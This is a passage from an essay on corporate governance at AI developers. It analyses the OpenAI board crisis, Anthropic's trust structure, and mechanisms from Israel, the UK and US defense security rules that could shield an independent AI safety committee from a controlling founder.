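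Another interpretation is that the directors were more to blame. The four of them had a majority on the board, but they published only a short blog post, gave the staff almost no explanation, had not prepared the largest investor, and replaced their interim chief executive within two days. According to OpenAI's summary of the investigation, they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. A board that had published specific evidence and had a respected successor ready might have kept more of the staff. Hollinger's special committee was better equipped when it took on Conrad Black, with lawyers, investigators and, eventually, a court order.

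Altman's supporters could add that the employees were a useful check on four people who answered to nobody. The employees knew him and his work well, and they risked their own jobs. But their letter is evidence of whom they wanted to work for, not of whether he had told the board the truth, because most of them had no way of knowing that.

Altman didn't get everything he wanted. He and Brockman returned without board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted the investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended. But most of the directors who had tried to remove him were gone, and he was still running the company.

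The episode is good evidence that a founder can prevail without votes if the staff and the money would leave with him. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a committee blocked the release of one dangerous model. Employees who would quit over the loss of their chief executive might accept a three-month delay, particularly if some of the safety staff had asked for it. The power to halt a release may therefore be easier to use than the power to dismiss the person who ordered it.

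Anthropic's trustees face the same difficulty. They can replace four directors, who can dismiss Dario Amodei, but six other founders and most of the staff might object. Anthropic has also given those groups formal powers that OpenAI's employees lacked. If Mowshowitz is right about the trust agreement, the founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

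### Trusting the people in charge

Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen," but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who become trustees. The same is true of OpenAI's foundation. Both designs remove investors' power to dismiss the people in charge, in the hope that those people will act for the public good, but the public can't vote them out either if they don't.

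Anthropic makes a similar case for its founders, whom it describes in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." This is Goshen and Hamdani's argument about a founder's vision, with a public mission in place of high returns. It has some force, because investors with a majority of the votes might well have pushed an AI company to release models faster, and the founders gave up the right to choose most of the directors when they could probably have kept it. But, as is usual with this argument, the founders are judging their own fitness. Popular AI grants that the structure could protect long-term research from impatient shareholders, but objects that a few people will decide how safe Claude has to be and who may use it.

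Aprill gives OpenAI's structure qualified support. She thinks the settlement with the attorneys general is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. The main advantage of OpenAI's structure over Anthropic's is that public officials negotiated it and can enforce it. Its main disadvantage is the overlap between the boards, which Anthropic avoids by keeping trustees off its board.

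It is harder to tell whether either controller would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. As a test, Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost.

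Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate of what a 90-day pause would cost. Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. If the spending were spread evenly over ten years, 90 days of it would come to about $20 billion. Anthropic could therefore afford a single pause even if all its income stopped, and it would still earn money from its existing models during the delay.

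The greater pressure probably comes from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI faster, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company understates both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Directors who believe that falling behind would defeat the mission have a reason to approve a risky release, even if they own no shares and do not fear shareholders. The trustees' lack of equity does not protect against that argument, and neither does the rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety.

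## Ways to protect a committee from the controller

Controlled companies must have independent audit committees partly because people outside the company rely on its accounts. Similar reasoning could support a law requiring AI developers to have an independent safety committee. Such a law would have to stop the controller from replacing the committee's members. Israel, the UK and a US defense agency have each tried ways to do this for other kinds of directors.

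### From accounts to AI safety

The case for an independent safety committee is in one respect stronger than the case for an independent audit committee. A majority owner can accept a business risk on the company's behalf, and public shareholders arguably accept it too when they buy shares at a price that reflects the founder's control. But the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have owned a share or used the product. The controller has no right to accept the risk for that person, and a discount on the shares doesn't compensate them.

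This argument shows that outsiders need protection, but not that a board committee should provide it. Governments usually deal with dangerous products through regulators and lawsuits. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, whoever sits on the board. A committee would be a poor substitute for a regulator, but it is useful alongside one, mainly because its members can see test results and release plans before anyone outside the company knows that a model exists.

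Another objection to copying the audit committee is that the committee relies on detailed accounting standards and an outside auditor. The standards cover how to report a loan or a sale, and the auditor checks whether the company followed them. A committee member who isn't an accountant can learn a lot by asking whether the auditor disagreed with management. People in AI safety agree much less about which tests a model should pass, and the field has no outside auditor with the same standing. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and another founder normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

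If there are no clear standards, a safety committee could approve almost anything without obviously failing at its job. A controller could also call an unusually cautious member incompetent, and the member would struggle to prove otherwise. Still, a committee doesn't need settled standards to demand test results before a release, hire its own testers or ask for a delay. A government can also require something like an auditor, as the FTC did with the outside assessor for Meta's privacy program.

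### Giving public shareholders a vote on members

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, propose that public shareholders help choose at least two directors. A new candidate would need both the controller's support and a majority of the votes cast by public shareholders. After that, public shareholders alone would decide whether to re-elect or remove the director.

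Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes, the public has 40% and everyone votes. A new candidate needs the founder's support and more than half of the public's votes. If the founder later opposes the director's re-election, the founder's votes don't count, and the director needs just over 20% of all votes to stay.

This would change the incentives of the director in the earlier example, who risked losing $300,000 a year by blocking a $100 million overpayment to the controller. The director would now be more likely to lose the seat by approving the deal.

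The founder would still run the company, because these directors would be a minority of the board and would have special powers only over decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of public shareholders. Bebchuk and Hamdani would also let the controller reject new candidates, so that public shareholders can't force an unqualified director onto the board. Critics could fairly object that a divided board will argue more and trust managers less, but a board that gets along does little for public shareholders when the founder is overcharging the company.

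Delaware could encourage companies to appoint such directors without requiring it. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, criticize Senate Bill 21 for letting independent directors alone clear most deals with a controller, except those that take the company private. They argue that directors may depend more on the controller when the company stays public, because they may want to remain on its board. Under their proposal, directors could protect a deal that keeps the company public from close court review only if public shareholders had approved their appointment. Where the law already requires a shareholder vote, a majority of the public shareholders would have to approve the decision itself.

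That would give a founder who wants to do business with the company a good reason to accept these directors, but little reason to accept an independent safety committee, because courts rarely review decisions to release products the way they review deals with a controller.

### External directors in Israel

Israel requires every public company to have at least two external directors independent of the controller and the controller's other companies, according to the OECD's *Case study on Israel*. The requirement suits a market where 88% of listed companies had a controlling shareholder around 2010. Bebchuk and Hamdani, who worked on the Israeli reforms and so are not neutral judges of them, had recommended letting public shareholders choose these directors outright.

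*Amendment No. 16 to the Companies Law (Improving Corporate Governance)* (2011), a memo by the law firm Meitar, explains the rules that took effect that year. An external director can serve three terms of three years each. To be elected for the first time, a director needs the controller's support in practice, as well as a majority of the votes cast by shareholders who are neither the controller nor personally interested in the result.

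Shareholders with at least 1% of the votes can renominate an external director for a second or third term over the controller's objection. A majority of the disinterested votes is then enough to reelect the director, if the supporters hold at least 2% of all votes in the company. All external directors sit on the audit committee, and one of them must chair it.

The first election has a loophole. A candidate who loses among disinterested shareholders still wins if the votes against come to no more than 2% of all votes in the company. For example, if a company has a 60% controller and public shareholders cast only 3% of the company's votes, 1.2% for the candidate and 1.8% against, the candidate joins the board. Public shareholders can therefore block a candidate only if enough of them vote. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research from around the time of the reform that found Israeli institutional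 investors did not vote in these elections, even though they could have blocked the controller's candidates.

The thresholds would also work differently in the United States, because Israel requires listed companies to give every share one vote. At Meta, where Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, public shareholders would need to own about 4.4% of the company to have 2% of the votes.

Israel's Justice Ministry has proposed replacing the external directors at companies without a controller with a requirement for a majority-independent board, according to Glass Lewis' *Israeli Justice Ministry Proposes Amendments to Governance Rules for Non-Controlled Companies*. US exchanges also require a majority-independent board only at companies without a controller, but they require no substitute at controlled companies, while Israel gives public shareholders a say over two directors.

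### Two votes in the UK

In the UK, a company with a controlling shareholder must hold two votes on each independent director, one of all shareholders and one of the independent shareholders. The candidate has to win both. If the candidate loses, the company can try again between 90 and 120 days later, and this time the candidate needs only a majority of all shareholders, under *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application*, part of the listing rules of the FCA, the financial regulator.

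A controller with 60% of the votes can therefore put a friend on the board in about three months, even if every other shareholder objects. Mondaq's *New dual process for appointing independent directors* describes the wait as a cooling-off period in which the two sides can talk. Public shareholders can delay and embarrass the controller, which may discourage a very poor choice.

The UK rule does even less for a director who has angered the controller. The controller can vote against that director's re-election, and public shareholders can't override the result. The controller can also remove the director before then. This table compares the main systems, based mostly on Bebchuk and Hamdani's classification:

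| System | Who decides on first appointment | Who decides on re-election | Who decides on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual US rule | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| UK | Both must agree, but the controller can win a later vote | Same | Controller |
| Israel | Both must agree | Public shareholders can re-elect alone | Both must agree |
| Old Amex rule | Public shareholders | Public shareholders | Public shareholders |
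| Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal | Both must agree | Public shareholders | Public shareholders |

An old American Stock Exchange rule let holders of low-vote shares elect at least a quarter of the board. The rule lapsed in the mid-1980s, but Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a count of 26 dual-class companies that still had such an arrangement in 2012, including the New York Times Company. In Italy, public shareholders can elect at least one director, and they proposed candidates in 40% of the elections covered by a 2013 study.

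### Fixed terms and removal only for cause

A charter can also make committee members harder to remove, without changing who elects them. Suppose a safety committee has three members with six-year terms, one term ends every two years, and shareholders can remove a member early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A founder who fell out with the whole committee would need two to four years to replace a majority, depending on when the next term ended, and an AI developer could release many models in that time.

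Delaware companies already use staggered terms, usually to protect a whole board from a takeover. Staggered terms would protect a committee better if members could serve only once, because they would have no reason to seek reappointment by pleasing the founder. They might still hope for a job or a business deal afterward. Israel bars the company, its controller and the controller's other companies from employing an external director, or paying for the director's services, for two years after the director leaves. The ban covers some of the rewards that Da Lin described, but not an introduction to another founder.

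Allowing removal only for cause may leave the company stuck with a member who turns out to be bad at the job. The founder would also still choose every member. The strength of the protection depends on how "cause" is defined. Bebchuk and Hamdani expect a controller with good lawyers to give some other reason for removing a director who resists. The clause that protects Meta's privacy committee has the same weakness. A charter would need to exclude opposition to a release from the definition of cause and leave disputes to a court.

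It would also need to fix the committee's size and powers. Otherwise the founder could leave the three members in place and add four friendlier ones, or give their work to another committee.

### Government approval of directors

The US government already approves some company directors. A company that works on classified contracts needs a security clearance, and it can keep one under foreign control only if the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is satisfied that the foreign owner can't access classified information. The agency has several standard agreements for this, described in its *Mitigation Agreements*.

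Under a special security agreement, the board has three outside directors, one or two company officers, and one or two representatives of the foreign owner. The outside directors must be US citizens with security clearances. They and the cleared officers form a Government Security Committee that oversees classified and export-controlled work. The owner's representatives still have a say in the rest of the business.

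A proxy agreement goes much further by giving the foreign owner's votes to three government-approved citizens, who run the company independently. They need the owner's consent only for a few major steps, such as a merger, the sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy filing. Both kinds of agreement expire after five years.

The foreign owner usually nominates the outside directors, and the agency decides whether to accept them. Its standard of independence is stricter than the exchanges' tests. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), a white paper the agency published under its earlier name, the Defense Security Service, says nominees should have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the owner, although the agency can make exceptions. The agency also considers whether nominees have enough time, and expects to reject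 anyone who already sits on more than three other boards.

The agency can withdraw its approval of a director who isn't doing the job, after giving notice and a chance to respond. The owner has less freedom to remove one. Brower and Capito (2025) write in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a parent must usually notify the government before removing an outside director, who may then complain that the parent is trying to take improper control. Because the same agency decides on their clearance, few owners want that dispute.

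This is the closest US model for a safety committee, because the directors protect people other than shareholders. But even the milder agreement takes control of the board away from the owner, which a safety committee would not have to do. Brower and Capito, who advise companies on these agreements, object that owners may be unable to fix a badly run business. The directors must put national security first and the company and its shareholders second, and some may be too quick to treat what suits the company as a matter of national security. The Defense Security Service acknowledged that these boards must serve "multiple masters."

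Two further problems would arise with AI. First, foreign owners accept the agreements because they would otherwise lose classified work, so the government would need something equally valuable to withhold from an AI developer, such as a license. Second, governments also buy AI and compete with other countries over it, so officials who wanted a powerful model quickly might approve directors who would not get in the way. This is simpler with classified information, which the agency has every reason to want protected.

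### Appointment by an outside body

A body that belongs to neither the controller nor the government could choose the committee's members instead. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are existing examples, but each elects most or all of its company's board. A narrower version would give an outside body a special share that elects two or three directors, who would form the safety committee. On a board of nine, the founder would still choose at least six.

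Letting an outside body choose the committee's members might appeal to founders who want to keep control of strategy. It would also allow that body to look for expertise in AI safety, which shareholders have little reason to put first. But somebody has to choose the body's own members, and a body that picks its own successors, like Anthropic's trust, may grow careless or too friendly with management. Several institutions, such as a university, a scientific academy and a consumer group, could each appoint one committee member. That would make the committee harder to capture, though perhaps also less able to agree.

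### Ending the extra votes after seven years

A sunset clause limits the controller's power directly by putting an end date on unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors proposed a seven-year limit to SpaceX, with an option to extend it, and wants every company with unequal voting rights to accept the same terms. It has petitioned both exchanges to require this and has drafted federal legislation that would do the same. It also keeps a list of directors who approved unequal voting rights before an IPO, for members who may want to vote against them.

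The effect of a sunset clause depends on how much of the company the founder owns. Facebook went public in 2012, so a seven-year sunset clause would have ended its extra votes in 2019. If every Meta share had one vote today, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would drop from about 61% to 13.5%, and other shareholders could replace the directors on any committee.

At SpaceX, the same clause would take effect in 2033. If it also ended the separate Class B seats, Musk's stake of roughly 42% would carry the same share of the votes, and SpaceX would no longer be a controlled company on those votes alone. But a stake that size is usually enough to win board elections, so he would probably still choose the directors in most years.

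Public shareholders can extend the time limit for a founder they trust, which largely answers the usual objection that a fixed date may remove a good founder too early. The evidence that dual-class companies lose value with age also supports a time limit, but only for the shareholders' benefit. For AI safety, seven years is a long time to wait, and power then passes to people who may not want a cautious committee.

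### Why shareholders may be poor guardians of public safety

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it longer. An early release carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to other people. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even if the company had to pay out all its value in damages, their expected loss would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. They come out $10 billion ahead on average. The expected harm to other people is $50 billion, and damages would cover only $10 billion of it.

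The founder and the public shareholders would each share in the gain from the release, so a committee that answered to public shareholders would have no financial reason to stop it. The directors Bebchuk and Hamdani propose would not even have a special role, because the decision involves no conflict between the controller and other shareholders.

Some investors might see it differently. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would bear part of the losses from a disaster that damaged the whole economy, and its members would have to live through it. But such a fund may also own shares in the developer's suppliers and customers, which gain from a faster release. Because its managers vote at thousands of companies, they would struggle to judge the risks of one model. A founder who cares about their reputation or the public might sometimes be more cautious than the shareholders.

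Votes by public shareholders are a good way to protect a committee that reviews the founder's pay or transactions with the company. For a safety committee, approval by a government or an outside body makes more sense, because either can represent people at risk who don't own shares.

### How companies might respond

Companies could avoid a state law by reincorporating in another state, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas. A state that required a well-protected safety committee might therefore lose developers to states that didn't. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, argue that Delaware loosened its limits on controllers to try to protect its leading position as a home for companies. An exchange acting alone could similarly lose listings to other exchanges, a problem the NYSE faced in the 1980s. A federal law like the one behind Rule 10A-3 would avoid both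 problems for any company that wanted a US listing.

But a company can stay private. SpaceX did so for more than two decades, and OpenAI still has no listed shares. A rule that applied only to listed companies would not have covered either of them while they were private, and it might give a founder one more reason to put off an IPO. A dangerous model does as much harm whether or not its developer is listed, so it would be better to base the requirement on the models a company builds.

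The law would also need to cover the part of the company that does the most advanced research. Brower and Capito suggest that foreign owners consider moving classified work into a lower subsidiary, so that the government's restrictions don't apply to the whole business. This is sensible and legal, but an AI developer could use the same idea to put its most advanced research in a separate company that the safety committee didn't oversee.

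Job security doesn't help directors who don't know there is something to object to. A controller's easiest response to these protections is to comply with them and tell the committee very little. Managers could deliver test results the night before a release or hide a bad one in a thousand pages. Hollinger's audit committee relied on what Black's deputy told it, and Helen Toner said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

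The defense agency tries to prevent this by giving the security committee its own sources of information. The company's security officer and technology control officer advise the committee directly. The Defense Security Service also wanted outside directors to visit sites, talk to staff between meetings and take concerns straight to the agency. A safety committee could have similar access to the people who test models, a confidential channel for staff and a budget that managers don't control.

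Deadlines would also help. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release, and that a board committee should hear promptly about any safeguard managers bypass. A law could go further and bar a release until the committee has had the test results for a set number of days.

### What the four companies already have

The table shows which of these protections already apply to the committee that oversees AI at each company. SpaceX's June prospectus listed no such committee, so its column describes the whole board.

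| Protection | SpaceX | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders choose or can veto members | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed terms or limits on removal | No | Partly: two-thirds vote to remove a member over privacy work | Partly: founders can't remove directors the trust elects | No |
| Government approves members | No | No, but the FTC requires a privacy committee | No | No, but two attorneys general can enforce safety conditions |
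| Outside body appoints members | No | No | Yes, the trust | Partly: the foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's |
| Extra votes expire | No time limit | No time limit | Founders' share ends once too few founders remain | Not applicable |

SpaceX has none of these protections, although Musk could add most of them without giving up control of the company's strategy. Meta already has a partly protected committee, so the simplest improvement would be to extend its removal clause to AI safety and to annual elections. Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most to take the choice of members away from founders and investors. Their committees are more exposed to the trust and the foundation, and neither company lets a government or the public reject a trustee or foundation director who is unlikely to stand up to management.
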